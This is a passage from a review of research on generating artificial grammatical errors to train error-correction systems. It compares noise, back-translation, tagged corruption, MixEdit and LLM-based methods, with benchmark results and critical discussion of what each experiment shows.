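More artificial data can make up for less realistic errors: ten times as much random noise (42.0) did slightly better than the smaller amount of back-translation (41.1). That is often a good trade, because random noise takes almost no effort to make, while a back-translation generator needs corrected text to learn from. But the extra data only helps if the program trains on it first and is then fine-tuned on real errors. When the researchers mixed the artificial and real data together, raising the back-translated pairs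 from 1.4 million to 14 million barely changed the score, which went from 40.4 to 40.3. They suspect that the artificial pairs, by then 25 times as numerous as the real ones, outweighed them. Fine-tuning uses only real errors, so it can undo habits the program picked up earlier.

That probably explains why such extreme error rates do no harm in pre-training. Ingólfsdóttir, Ragnarsson and colleagues (2023), in *Byte-Level Grammatical Error Correction Using Synthetic and Curated Corpora*, generated 35 million faulty Icelandic sentences with random noise and hand-written rules, then fine-tuned on about 64,000 real ones. They found that very heavy noise worked best, because with less of it one of their models mostly copied its input. They therefore applied the random kinds in 80% of cases and the rule-based ones wherever a rule fitted. Rozovskaya and colleagues had seen the same problem with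 preposition errors at the learners' natural rate.

More artificial data brings diminishing returns. Kiyono and colleagues' best single model on the development set was pre-trained on 70 million back-translated pairs and scored 45.9, only 1.4 points more than with 14 million. Adding some random noise during fine-tuning didn't help. The source of the clean text they corrupted also made little difference, as news, Wikipedia and Simple Wikipedia gave scores within a point of one another.

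Their final system, which combined several networks and added artificial misspellings, scored 65.0 on CoNLL-2014 and 69.8 on the BEA-2019 test set. A second version corrected only the sentences that a separate detector had marked as faulty. It scored 70.2 on BEA-2019 but 64.7 on CoNLL-2014, so the paper's headline scores, 65.0 and 70.2, come from different systems. Edinburgh's system had scored 64.16 on CoNLL-2014 and 69.47 on BEA-2019. Seventy million learned errors and 100 million spellchecker errors thus produced nearly the same scores, each as part of an elaborate system.

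In *Grammatical Error Correction with Denoising Autoencoder*, Pajak and Gonczarek (2021) started from a general-purpose network that had learned to restore damaged text but had never been trained on artificial grammar errors. They fine-tuned it for GEC, combined the outputs of several saved versions and scored 73.90 on the BEA-2019 test set, above every entry in the restricted track. Some of that must be due to the stronger starting network, but the result shows that a system can do well even if the damage in its pre-training text doesn't resemble learners' errors.

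### Wikipedia edits and round-trip translation

If only volume mattered, natural errors would have no advantage over artificial ones in a large enough collection. *Corpora Generation for Grammatical Error Correction* (Lichtarge, Alberti and colleagues, 2019) compared two collections from English Wikipedia, each of about 4.1 billion words.

One dataset came from the revision history. It has about 170 million sentence pairs, each showing the text before and after an editor saved a change, with a few artificial misspellings added. People really made the other errors, but most of the changes aren't grammatical corrections. Editors also add facts, cut clauses and undo vandalism, and the researchers filtered out very little of this.

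For the other, the researchers translated correct sentences into French, German, Japanese or Russian and back, and used the result as the faulty version. Translating through Japanese turned "makes its second and final appearance" into "is the final appearance of the second time". Translation programs don't confuse "your" with "you're", so the researchers added such mistakes at the rates they had measured in the revision history, along with random misspellings.

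The next table shows F0.5 on the CoNLL-2014 essays before and after fine-tuning on Lang-8. A program trained on Lang-8 alone scored 31.7.

| Pre-training data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia revisions | 46.1 | 55.8 |
| Round-trip translation | 38.0 | 56.7 |

Natural errors gave scores 8 points higher at first and 1 point lower at the end. (Another table in the paper gives the translation program's scores as 35.2 and 56.0, which leads to the same conclusion.) Part of the early lead came from letting the program correct a sentence repeatedly, making only high-confidence changes each time. For example, "this is nto the pizzza that i ordering" took four passes to repair. Repeated correction raised the revisions program's score from 42.2 to 46.1 but did not help the translation program until after fine-tuning.

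Resemblance to the test essays mattered more before fine-tuning than after. Before fine-tuning, Japanese gave the best results, with 38.1 against 30.0 to 31.8 for the other three languages. Lichtarge and colleagues think this is because errors from Japanese translation look like those in the CoNLL essays, whose writers mostly spoke Chinese. After fine-tuning, Japanese still came first, but by only 1.5 to 2.9 points.

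### The two competition recipes under equal conditions

White and Rozovskaya compared the Edinburgh and Kakao systems' methods of making errors, using the same type of network, clean news sentences and settings for both. Kakao's dictionary came from 2,000 sentences of the BEA-2019 training set. Each system was an ensemble of four networks, and the artificial data held 50 million words except where noted in the table. The BEA-2019 columns show scores on the development set.

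| Training data | BEA-2019: spellchecker | BEA-2019: learners' edits | FCE: spellchecker | FCE: learners' edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial only | 22.29 | 25.05 | 28.81 | 22.43 |
| Artificial only, 500 million words | 26.91 | 31.03 | 30.01 | 25.95 |
| Plus BEA-2019 training set | 32.85 | 35.90 | 32.50 | 32.06 |
| Plus FCE training set | 26.06 | 30.05 | 36.40 | 34.80 |
| Plus FCE, NUCLE and Lang-8 | 37.65 | 39.62 | 46.07 | 44.59 |
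| Plus all four corpora | 40.48 | 42.22 | 44.93 | 44.38 |

Without real data, systems trained on artificial errors modeled on learners' edits scored 2.8 points higher on the corpus the edits came from, but 6.4 points lower on the FCE essays. In that setting, imitating the wrong group of writers hurt more than imitating the right group helped. With all the learner data, the gaps shrank to 1.7 and 0.6 points.

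With ten times as much artificial data, the method based on learners' edits increased its lead over the spellchecker method on the BEA-2019 corpus from 2.8 to 4.1 points. Adding real text helped more than adding artificial text. An extra 450 million artificial words raised the spellchecker method's BEA-2019 score by 4.6 points, while about 600,000 words from the BEA-2019 training set raised it by 10.6.

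White and Rozovskaya mixed the artificial and real data, which Kiyono and colleagues had found to be the weaker way to use a lot of artificial data. They also didn't train a program on real data alone, so the table can't show how much either kind of noise helped when added to the learner corpora.

The F0.5 scores by error type explain most of the pattern. They come from testing programs trained only on 50 million artificial words on the BEA-2019 development set.

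| Error type | Share of errors (%) | Spellchecker | Learners' edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punctuation | 19.8 | 28.87 | 38.13 |
| Determiner | 10.7 | 25.98 | 25.53 |
| Preposition | 9.9 | 16.37 | 15.54 |
| Verb tense | 6.3 | 7.34 | 20.14 |
| Spelling | 5.2 | 63.37 | 6.69 |
| Noun number | 3.4 | 13.19 | 26.12 |
| Other | 13.1 | 8.84 | 2.07 |

Each program was good at finding the errors its generator made. The program trained on learners' edits found only 2% of misspellings, because misspellings seldom repeat and few get into a dictionary of common edits. The program trained on spellchecker noise found 58% of misspellings but only 2.5% of wrong tenses. Theory predicts this coverage problem. Spelling errors are more common in FCE, which is probably why the spellchecker method did so well there.

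The two methods performed nearly equally on determiners and prepositions. In theory, realistic placement matters most for these errors, but neither method places errors by context, so the experiment provides little evidence about that prediction.

A kind of error missing from the artificial data is easy to handle if a tool for it exists. White and Rozovskaya also ran a spellchecker over the test text before correction. With 500 million artificial words, errors based on learners' edits then scored higher on both corpora, by 34.94 to 26.41 on BEA-2019 and 34.15 to 30.37 on FCE. With all the real data, they stayed ahead by 3.3 points on BEA-2019 and 0.7 on FCE. So the gap had seemed to close partly because spelling errors were hiding an advantage in grammar.

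The corresponding figures for 50 million artificial words are unreliable. For learners' edits plus a spellchecker, the paper's table gives the same scores on both test sets (precision 37.04, recall 16.77 and F0.5 29.83), which is very unlikely for two different sets of essays. The paper's text gives F0.5 as 28.06 on BEA-2019 and 30.98 on FCE, so at least one version must be wrong. Both versions put the method slightly behind spellchecker noise on FCE, which scored 31.01, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusions here.

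### The errors that fine-tuning leaves

White and Rozovskaya did not break down their later results by error type. The Edinburgh team pre-trained two systems on the same spellchecker noise, then fine-tuned one on learner corpora and the other on Wikipedia edits. Comparing the two by error type helps to show where corrected learner text was needed. The scores are F0.5 for comparable ensembles on the BEA-2019 development set.

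| Error type | Fine-tuned on learner text | Fine-tuned on Wikipedia edits |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling | 75 | 73 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 69 | 66 |
| Noun number | 60 | 57 |
| Determiner | 57 | 49 |
| Preposition | 53 | 44 |
| Punctuation | 53 | 38 |
| Verb choice | 34 | 21 |
| Word order | 40 | 15 |

Learner text made little difference for misspellings and agreement, where the rule is the same whoever is writing. It made much more difference for punctuation, which depends partly on the annotators' taste, and for word order. The program had practised word order on millions of sentences in which the generator had randomly swapped neighbouring words, but learners misplace particular words, such as the adverb in "He only can look at the TV".

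Training on learner text also helped less when the writer was more proficient. The gap between the two systems was about 9 points for beginners and intermediate learners, 6 for advanced learners and 0.1 for native speakers. On the native-speaker part of the official test set, Edinburgh's low-resource system scored 72.25, higher than any system in the restricted track. Native writers make slips, which random noise may imitate fairly well.

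Lichtarge and colleagues measured F0.5 on the CoNLL-2014 essays for two kinds of pre-training, before and after fine-tuning on the same Lang-8 data. The scores show which differences between the two remain after fine-tuning.

| Error type | Revisions, before | Revisions, after | Translation, before | Translation, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noun choice | 24.1 | 28.6 | 8.6 | 27.5 |
| Verb choice | 36.1 | 47.1 | 20.7 | 45.2 |
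| Determiner | 31.3 | 57.2 | 27.4 | 57.7 |
| Word form | 64.5 | 66.1 | 38.7 | 59.3 |
| Spelling | 60.6 | 69.2 | 51.0 | 58.5 |
| Punctuation | 26.7 | 29.5 | 29.8 | 18.4 |

For nouns, verbs and determiners, fine-tuning removed nearly all of the gap. For wrong word forms, such as an adjective where a noun should be, it cut the gap from 26 points to 7. The gap in spelling stayed at about 10 points, presumably because Lang-8 can't cover all the possible misspellings. Punctuation got worse in one program and better in the other. Lang-8's volunteers left many errors uncorrected, so fine-tuning on it may have taught the translation program to ignore some of them.

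Real data therefore makes up for crude noise best on errors that have few variants and occur often, such as determiner errors. It helps less with errors that take many forms, each of them rare. Crude noise can produce some of these, such as misspellings. Word choice errors are harder to produce, because the wrong word is often related to the right one by meaning, and a spellchecker would never suggest "look at" for "watch". Kakao's dictionary would contain that error only if it had occurred at least four times, and Kakao's second rule only changes a verb's form. Choe and colleagues attribute their low scores on word choice partly to annotators, who differ in what they count as natural English. Their final system was trained on 45 million artificial pairs and all the public learner corpora, and on the BEA-2019 test set it found 85% of subject-verb agreement errors and 8% of wrongly chosen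 verbs.

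## Experiments that set the mix of errors deliberately

The competition systems differed in many ways at once, so their scores can't show whether it helped to match learners' proportions of errors. Testing this requires a generator whose mix of errors researchers can choose while keeping the clean text, the network and the amount of data fixed. Stahlberg and Kumar (2021) built one at Google and described it in *Synthetic Data Generation for Grammatical Error Correction with Tagged Corruption Models*.

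### Asking for a particular kind of error

A tagged corruption model is a back-translation generator that takes a clean sentence and an ERRANT error type, called the tag, and tries to produce a version of the sentence with that kind of error. Stahlberg and Kumar's procedure has five steps:

1. Run ERRANT on learners' sentences and their corrections to label the edits.
2. Turn each pair into training examples. The input is the corrected sentence with a tag in front, and the output is what the learner wrote. A pair with three types of error appears three times, once with each tag.
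3. Train a network on these examples.
4. Run ERRANT on a development set to find the share of each error type in it.
5. Draw a tag for each clean sentence at random, using those shares as probabilities, and run the generator.

The generator turned "There were a lot of sheep" into "There was a lot of sheep" with the agreement tag, "There were lot of sheep" with the determiner tag and "There were a lot of sheeps" with the noun-inflection tag. Its errors don't always match the tag. For example, the verb-inflection tag also produced "sheeps". Because the generator learned from whole learner sentences, it can also add errors of other types, so the tags set the proportions of each type only approximately.

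In a first test, Stahlberg and Kumar took about 60,000 corrected sentences from the BEA-2019 and FCE training sets, discarded the learners' original versions and generated new errors in the proportions of the BEA-2019 development set. Some of their generators were ordinary Transformers, and others used Seq2Edits, a design that outputs a list of labelled edits instead of the full sentence. The researchers then fine-tuned the same GEC program on each version of the data and scored it on the BEA-2019 development set.

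| Source of the errors | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning on this data | 57.0 | 12.8 | 33.7 |
| Transformer, no tags | 57.6 | 20.6 | 42.4 |
| Transformer, tags | 53.5 | 18.5 | 38.8 |
| Seq2Edits, no tags | 53.4 | 20.6 | 40.5 |
| Seq2Edits, tags | 54.4 | 29.0 | 46.3 |
| Seq2Edits, first edit forced to fit the tag | 59.4 | 27.2 | 48.0 |
| Real learners | 56.5 | 35.2 | 50.4 |

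The best artificial errors gave 14.3 points, compared with 16.7 for real errors. Tags helped only with Seq2Edits and made the ordinary Transformer's errors less useful. The gain with Seq2Edits doesn't show that matching the mix of errors was the cause, because tags also make the generator produce kinds of error that it would otherwise avoid. To separate the two effects, Stahlberg and Kumar had to compare one set of proportions with another.

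### Matched and unmatched proportions

They did this on a much larger scale, with 200 million sentences from the web. They set the tags to match the proportions of error types in three different development sets in turn, then gave all 25 types equal shares. They also ran a generator without tags. Each GEC program was pre-trained on the resulting data and Wikipedia data, then trained on Lang-8, and finally on the BEA-2019 and FCE training sets. CoNLL-2013 is the test set from the competition held a year before CoNLL-2014. The JFLEG column gives GLEU scores, and the other columns give F0.5.

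| Proportions of error types | BEA-2019 development set | CoNLL-2013 | JFLEG development set |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tags | 51.4 | 47.9 | 57.1 |
| As in BEA-2019 | 54.7 | 51.9 | 58.5 |
| As in CoNLL-2013 | 53.9 | 50.8 | 58.1 |
| As in JFLEG | 53.8 | 51.0 | 58.4 |
| Equal shares | 54.5 | 51.1 | 58.3 |

Tags improved every score, but the proportions they followed made little difference. If matching caused the gain, each test set's own proportions should score highest in its column, but on CoNLL-2013 they scored lowest of the four. The table shows results for a generator that sampled its words, and Stahlberg and Kumar repeated the experiment with beam search. Across the two experiments, which give six comparisons in total, the matched proportions came first twice and last three times. Chance alone would put them first once or twice. Equal shares of each error type, which no group of learners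 produces, scored within 0.8 points of the best mix in every column of the table.

Stahlberg and Kumar concluded that, in pre-training, a generator's ability to make diverse errors matters more than matching a particular distribution of errors. This fits the theory, which predicts that leaving out a kind of error does more harm than getting its share wrong. The experiment can't rule out a small benefit from matching the distribution. Each figure is the best of five training runs, so gaps of a few tenths of a point may be noise, and training on real learner text at the end could have corrected any wrong proportions.

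Before fine-tuning, the tags made a far larger difference. In one comparison, every method corrupted the same clean text, the corrected side of Wikipedia revisions. Untagged corruption gave an F0.5 of 14.3, with a recall of only 4.0. Translation into German and back gave an F0.5 of 24.3, and tagged corruption gave 33.3.

The final system combined five ordinary Transformers and scored 74.9 on the BEA-2019 test set and 68.3 on CoNLL-2014. A single Transformer scored 70.4 and 66.6. The best earlier systems in Stahlberg and Kumar's comparison scored 73.7 and 66.8.

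### Artificial errors for native writers

One of their experiments seems to favour matching. The BEA-2019 development set labels sentences by the writer's level: beginner, intermediate, advanced or native speaker. Stahlberg and Kumar split each group in two, measured the proportions of error types in one half and tested on the other, which left about 500 sentences per test. They again added artificial errors to the corrected BEA-2019 and FCE sentences, this time in each group's proportions.

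| Fine-tuning data | Beginner | Intermediate | Advanced | Native |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real learner errors | 50.3 | 51.5 | 44.1 | 42.1 |
| Beginners' proportions | 47.4 | 46.2 | 39.0 | 39.0 |
| Intermediate learners' proportions | 47.1 | 46.0 | 40.9 | 38.0 |
| Advanced learners' proportions | 47.1 | 46.2 | 37.1 | 39.1 |
| Native speakers' proportions | 47.8 | 49.2 | 42.8 | 42.9 |

On native speakers' writing, training on artificial errors in native proportions gave a score 0.8 points higher than training on real pairs. But the real pairs all came from learners, so the comparison is between natural errors by the wrong group of writers and artificial errors in the right group's proportions. The result resembles White and Rozovskaya's finding that errors copied from practice-website users did badly on exam scripts. A gap of 0.8 points on 500 sentences is also small, and the paper reports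 no significance test.

The rest of the table does not fit well with the idea that artificial errors should match the writers' own mix. Native speakers' error proportions gave the best artificial data for every group, including beginners, and the advanced learners' own proportions did worst on those learners' sentences. Native speakers make more punctuation and spelling errors than learners do, and fewer determiner errors. The program had already trained on Lang-8, which has comparatively few punctuation errors, so the native mix may have helped by giving it practice that it lacked.

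### Four languages with less data

In 2024, Stahlberg and Kumar applied the same method to German, Spanish, Romanian and Russian. ERRANT is for English, so they wrote a simpler labelling tool that works across languages. It looks only at words, so its error types do not cover mistakes in the structure of a clause or in how sentences connect. To generate errors, they fine-tuned PaLM 2, a Google language model, on the corrected text of all four languages together. The model produced 2.5 million faulty sentences per language, with error tags in the same proportions as in that language's development set.

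The table shows how many points of F0.5 each model gained from training on the artificial data before the real data. The models were four sizes of the same multilingual network.

| Parameters in the GEC program | German | Spanish | Romanian | Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 580 million | 4.9 | 4.2 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| 1.2 billion | 1.2 | 3.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 |
| 3.7 billion | 1.1 | 1.7 | 0.4 | 3.2 |
| 13 billion | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.5 |

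The gains were largest for small networks and scarce data. Russian had the least corrected text and the biggest relative gain, with one network's score rising by 30%, from 22.8 to 29.6. The largest network gained at most about one point in any language. The gains can still be useful, since writing aids often run on small networks to respond quickly. Artificial data alone beat real data alone in only 3 of the 16 cases, two in Romanian and one in Russian. Stahlberg and Kumar did not try unmatched proportions in these languages, so the study gives no further evidence about matching.

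### Varying the rate and the ratio of changes

Tags set the proportions of errors, but the generator still determines the overall error rate. In *Controllable Data Synthesis Method for Grammatical Error Correction*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2019) varied both the proportions and the rate, using cruder errors. Their program changed each word of news text with a fixed probability, deleting it, inserting a random word beside it or replacing it with a random word. At a rate of 10%, one sentence about clinical studies contained "and Overmedicated running through June 2".

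For each of ten error rates, from 10% to 100% of words, the researchers made 1.25 million such sentences, about the same as the number of real pairs they had. They pre-trained a GEC program on each set, fine-tuned it on Lang-8 and NUCLE, and tested it on CoNLL-2014. Pre-training at rates below 30% didn't help, and at 10% the program did much worse than one with no pre-training. The best rate was 40%. Results changed little above that, and even rates of 80% or more were better than no pre-training.

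Too many errors did far less harm than too few, which agrees with Rozovskaya and colleagues' reasons for inflating error rates. The best artificial rate, 40%, was close to the real data's rate of about 34%. Both rates are high because Wang and colleagues counted every changed word and removed all the pairs that needed no correction. But the flat scores above 40% suggest that 40% did not work best because it was close to the real rate.

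Wang and colleagues next fixed the error rate at 30% and varied the ratio of missing, unnecessary and replaced words. Tripling the share of either missing or unnecessary words improved the correction of that type of error. Tripling the share of replaced words gave the worst overall result and did not improve the correction of replacements. The researchers suggest that the program learned insertions and deletions instead, because a replacement amounts to one of each. Another possible reason is that learners would seldom confuse a word drawn at random from the dictionary with the right one, so correcting such errors teaches the program little about real confusions.

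Of the errors in the real data, 29% were missing words, 12% were unnecessary words and 59% were replaced words. Artificial data with a ratio of 36:55:9 got the highest score, 50.0, beating data that copied the real ratio. The 36:55:9 ratio was chosen so that real and artificial errors together came to about a third of each kind. The result weakly supports the prediction that a more even mix can beat a matched one. The support is weak because three runs of one program that differed only in their random starting values scored between 47.9 and 49.7. Each result in these comparisons is an average of three such runs, which reduces the noise but does not remove it.

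Wang and colleagues also adjusted the mix of errors in back-translated data by discarding sentences. Pre-training on the unfiltered data gave worse results than no pre-training, because the data contained few errors. Dropping the sentences with the fewest errors raised the score by 0.76 points, and evening out the error types raised it further. For their final system, they generated 100 million back-translated sentences, kept only about 10 million, and added 90 million sentences with random changes.

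Scores kept improving as the artificial data grew from 1.25 million to 12.5 million sentences, and a rate of 40% gave better scores than 30% at every size. The final system scored 59.8 on CoNLL-2014, close to the 60.4 that Lichtarge and colleagues reached with Wikipedia revisions. Pre-training added more than 10 points on several types of error, including prepositions and pronouns, but the score fell by 5 points on word order errors, which the generator was not designed to produce.

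### Copying a corpus, or only its commonest errors

Kantor, Katz and colleagues at IBM (2019) copied learners' statistics more literally. In *Learning to combine Grammatical Error Corrections*, they measured how many corrections each sentence in the BEA-2019 training set has and how often each specific correction occurs. Their generator samples how many corrections to use, then which ones, and searches for a clean sentence in which it can reverse them all. To reverse the correction of "informations" to "information", for example, the generator must find a sentence that contains "information". But if the annotator had deleted a word, the generator inserts it at a random position.

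| Training data | Sentences | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Real BEA-2019 pairs | 34,000 | 23.2 |
| Artificial errors in corrected BEA-2019 text | 1,300,000 | 19.2 |
| Artificial errors in books | 650,000 | 14.8 |
| Artificial errors in books | 7,000,000 | 12.9 |

Training on about forty artificial sentences for every real one gave worse results than training on the real ones, even though the artificial sentences used the learners' own corrections and subject matter. Taking the clean text from books made the results slightly worse again, despite providing ten times as many sentences. Kantor and colleagues concluded that artificial data works better when it mimics the error distribution and uses text from the same source. Their published scores support only the claim about source, because they include no generator with a different error distribution.

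Takahashi, Katsumata and Komachi (2020), in *Grammatical Error Correction Using Pseudo Learner Corpus Considering Error Tendency of Learners*, compared random insertions, deletions, replacements and swaps with errors based on what learners of each language most often get wrong. The learner-based errors were in articles, noun number, prepositions and word forms for English, and mainly in spelling and noun case for Russian. The researchers kept the total number of errors similar. They chose each wrong form with equal probability from a short list, so they copied the kinds of error learners make but not how often learners make each particular substitution.

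With 10 million sentences chosen because they resembled learners' writing, the English score on CoNLL-2014 rose only from 57.3 to 57.6, while the Russian score rose from 12.2 to 35.2. In Russian, training on 4 million sentences with learner-like errors gave a score of 19.5, higher than training on 10 million with random errors. The Russian program had 54,000 real pairs to train on, fewer than half as many as the English one, so the result fits the pattern that realism matters most when real data is scarce.

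Most of the Russian gain probably came from better coverage of learners' errors, since recall rose sharply for spelling and noun case and stayed about the same for the other common types. Those two types make up a third of the errors in the Russian development set. A learner might write *v sochinenie* for *v sochinenii* ("in the essay"), but a random generator hardly ever changes the case ending of a Russian noun, and the program trained on random errors did not correct that mistake.

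A list of realistic errors can also be too narrow. In English, the recall of Takahashi and colleagues' program on prepositions fell because their generator only swapped common prepositions for one another and never added or removed any. In one essay, a student wrote "by such interactions" where the annotator wanted "through". The program trained on random errors corrected it, but the one trained on the short list changed "by" to "with" instead.

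### Putting errors where they are likely

None of these generators matches errors to the sentences they suit. Stahlberg and Kumar (2021) tried to do this with an algorithm that replaced random assignment. It gave each sentence the tag that produced the most probable faulty version, while keeping the overall proportions fixed. This method requires generating 25 versions of every sentence, and it scored 0.8 to 5.3 points lower than random tags across all five of their generators.

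This result is weak evidence against careful placement, because the algorithm used the generator's confidence in its output for a given tag instead of the probability that a learner would make that kind of error there. For "sheep", the noun-inflection tag gives "sheeps" with a probability of about 54%, since there is hardly any other way to get the plural wrong. The wrong-noun tag gives "seep" with a probability of under 4%, since there are so many wrong nouns. The algorithm therefore favours errors with one obvious form. Stahlberg and Kumar suspect that this made the data duller and more systematic.

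Rahman (2022), in *Judge a Sentence by Its Content to Generate Grammatical Errors*, came closer to the right probability with a two-stage method. First, a classifier trained on about 600,000 Lang-8 sentences with errors reads a correct sentence and predicts which of 24 error types a learner's version would contain. For "He has bought many shoes", one would expect an agreement error ("have") or a noun-number error ("shoe"). Then a generator takes the sentence and all the predicted types and writes the faulty version. The classifier is often wrong, with a precision of 39% and a recall of 42%.

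Rahman generated 700,000 sentences with the two-stage method and trained a small GEC program on them. A second program was trained on the same number of sentences from Stahlberg and Kumar's data, where the tags were random. On the BEA-2019 development set, the first program scored 30.3 and the second 26.3, with nearly all the difference in precision. Their scores on CoNLL-2014 were almost equal (34.2 and 33.9), and the first program did slightly worse on JFLEG. Adding the two-stage data to Lang-8 and FCE raised scores by 0.6 points on BEA-2019 and 0.2 on CoNLL-2014.

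The BEA-2019 result goes in the direction the theory predicts, but the two datasets came from different generators, and Rahman's method calls for several types of error per sentence. Running the same generator with its predicted tags shuffled among the sentences would have isolated the effect of matching tags to sentences. The method controls which sentence gets which types of error, but the generator still chooses the word.

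Better evidence on placement comes from an experiment with another purpose. *MixEdit* (Ye, Li and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to get more from real learner text. The method, also called MixEdit, replaces each learner's error, in the same place, with a different error that learners make with the same correct words. If a learner wrote "in Monday" for "on Monday", MixEdit might write "at Monday". The researchers compared this with the Kakao team's program, which draws on the same stock of learners' errors but puts them wherever the correct words occur. Both used the same 124,000 corrected sentences from BEA-2019, FCE and NUCLE.

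Programs trained on MixEdit's errors scored 50.3, close to the 51.0 for programs trained on the real errors. Kakao's method scored 41.1 at the best of five settings. At that setting, its recall was slightly higher than MixEdit's, but its precision was much lower (42% against 58%). Its precision was still far lower at settings where its recall was lower. A stricter threshold is therefore unlikely to close the gap, as the theory predicts for randomly placed errors. MixEdit also keeps the learners' number of errors per sentence, but a wrong error rate probably doesn't explain the lower score of Kakao's method, because its five settings covered a wide range of rates.

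The theory also predicts that adding real learner text will narrow the gap. When Ye and colleagues added the real sentences to each artificial set, the difference between the two methods at their best settings fell from 9.2 points to 0.4 (52.4 against 52.0). MixEdit can't replace a generator, because it works only on sentences where a person has already marked the errors.

### Measuring closeness and variety

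Ye and colleagues wanted a way to predict which artificial data would train a good program without training one every time. They proposed two measures, affinity for closeness to real errors and diversity for variety. Let P_art(x, y) be the share of all artificial edits in which the text x stands for the correct text y, and P_real(x, y) the same share in learners' writing. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, is

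KL(P_art ‖ P_real) = Σ P_art(x, y) × log( P_art(x, y) / P_real(x, y) )

It differs depending on which distribution comes first, so they average both directions and invert the result:

Affinity = 1 / ( ½ KL(P_art ‖ P_real) + ½ KL(P_real ‖ P_art) )

Diversity = −Σ P_art(x, y) × log P_art(x, y)

Suppose learners make only two errors, "in" for "on" 80% of the time and a missing "the" 20% of the time. Generator A makes each half of the time. With natural logarithms, the two divergences are 0.223 and 0.193, which gives an affinity of 4.8 and a diversity of 0.69. Generator B makes them 90% and 10% of the time. Its affinity is about 25 and its diversity 0.33, so B is closer to the learners and A is more varied. (One sentence in the paper describes a small affinity as a sign of closeness, but the formula and the results mean the opposite.)

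If a generator never makes an error that learners make, the second divergence is infinite. Ye and colleagues keep it finite by limiting which edits enter the sum. This also weakens the penalty for leaving out a kind of error, although such omissions are in theory among the most damaging mismatches.

All the results in the table come from the same 124,000 corrected sentences. The back-translation rows differ in the amount of random noise in the search (β in Xie and colleagues' method).

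| Errors | Affinity | Diversity | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | F0.5 with real data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | – | 8.78 | 56.0 | 37.6 | 51.0 | – |
| Random noise | 0.41 | 10.70 | 20.5 | 12.9 | 18.4 | 50.3 |
| Round-trip translation | 0.75 | 10.54 | 20.6 | 38.4 | 22.7 | 47.8 |
| Kakao's method (best setting) | 1.77 | 7.92 | 42.1 | 37.5 | 41.1 | 50.9 |
| Back-translation, β = 0 | 0.65 | 6.96 | 22.2 | 7.4 | 15.8 | 49.7 |
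| Back-translation, β = 6 | 1.57 | 8.22 | 49.3 | 43.0 | 47.9 | 52.3 |
| Back-translation, β = 12 | 1.45 | 8.84 | 41.4 | 50.6 | 43.0 | 51.2 |
| MixEdit | 2.33 | 8.52 | 57.7 | 33.2 | 50.3 | 52.4 |

Across the five methods, taking the best setting of each, affinity and F0.5 had a correlation of 0.95. On two other corpora, a cleaned version of Lang-8 and a collection of Chinese learners' essays, the correlations were 0.62 and 0.77. With only five points, a correlation must be above about 0.88 to pass the usual significance test, so these two do not. On the Chinese essays, the program trained with back-translation scored higher than the one trained with MixEdit (37.4 against 36.2), even though back-translation had a lower affinity. Ye and colleagues warn against using affinity as a precise predictor.

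Affinity also explains little of the difference between settings of a single method. Kakao's method can go over a sentence several times, adding errors on each pass. Between one pass and eight, affinity fell slightly, from 1.91 to 1.77, but the score rose from 28.7 to 41.1. Diversity and recall also rose. With back-translation, too, recall rose steadily as the noise increased, while precision peaked and then fell. Ye and colleagues conclude that diversity governs the balance between precision and recall, and that good artificial data combines high affinity with moderate diversity.

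In these experiments, however, the more diverse data also had more errors per sentence, because extra passes and extra noise both add errors. The rise in recall may therefore come from the higher error rate, as it did for Rozovskaya and colleagues. Diversity is also not enough by itself, since random noise was the most diverse data in the table and gave some of the worst results.

Adding real data again removed most of the differences. Without it, the methods' scores ranged from 15.8 to 50.3, and with it from 47.8 to 52.4. Random noise and round-trip translation combined with real data did worse than real data alone. Starting from a strong network had a similar effect. Ye and colleagues took BART, a general-purpose network already trained to restore damaged text, and pre-trained it on 8 million artificial sentences from each of the four older methods. The scores on CoNLL-2014 and BEA-2019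 changed by between −1.4 and +1.0 points. Random noise lowered both, presumably because BART had nothing left to learn from it.

*Evaluation of large-scale synthetic data for Grammar Error Correction* (Bannihatti Kumar, 2022) proposed three measures of artificial data: distribution match, diversity and reliability. It tested distribution match by comparing artificial errors with human-annotated text from the same source as the test set. Training on the human text gave a far higher score (46.1, against 14.0 and 15.1 for artificial errors), but the human text differed from the artificial data in much more than its proportions of error types. For diversity, the paper compared shares of ERRANT types but did not test whether they predict a program's score.

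Reliability is the share of sentences whose errors a person could plausibly have made. To estimate it, Bannihatti Kumar trained a classifier to distinguish real learner sentences from deliberately absurd ones, in which, for example, "abandon" became "associating". The classifier accepted 26% of a sample of back-translated sentences, 18% of Stahlberg and Kumar's tagged sentences and 10% of those from a rule-based generator.

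Bannihatti Kumar then fine-tuned GEC programs on either 50,000 accepted or 50,000 rejected sentences from the same generator. The accepted sentences gave better results than the rejected ones, by 4.0 points for tagged corruption, 1.7 for the rules and 4.9 for back-translation. This comes close to testing realism with the generator held fixed, although the accepted sentences may also have contained fewer errors.

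The order reversed in the comparison between generators. A program trained on the rule-based sentences that the classifier had rejected as implausible scored 46.7 on CoNLL-2014, while one trained on the tagged sentences that the classifier had accepted scored 40.6.

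## Errors written by large language models

Many error generators trained on corrected text needed half a million sentences or more. A large language model might need far fewer, because its training text contains plenty of faulty writing and anyone can ask it to put mistakes into a sentence. Some researchers fine-tune the model for back-translation, as Stahlberg and Kumar did with PaLM 2. Others only prompt it with a handful of examples.

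### Three languages with little learner text

In *To Err Is Human, but Llamas Can Learn It Too*, Luhtaru, Purason and colleagues (2024) tried both on Estonian, Ukrainian and German. They had about 9,000 corrected sentences for Estonian, 31,000 for Ukrainian and 19,000 for German. They started from versions of Llama 2, an open language model with 7 billion parameters, that had been trained further on text in each language. They trained one copy to make errors by back-translation and used it to add errors to a million correct sentences, mostly from the web. They trained another copy to correct those errors, then trained it further on the real pairs. The generator drew each word at random from its 50 most likely candidates, which should avoid the shortage of errors that Xie and colleagues found in plain back-translation.

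The team compared this with the kind of spellchecker noise the Edinburgh team used. It also gave GPT-4 and GPT-4-Turbo, OpenAI's leading models of 2023, four examples and asked them to correct the test sentences. The table shows F0.5 scores. The Ukrainian scores come from a different scoring tool, so they are not comparable with the other two columns.

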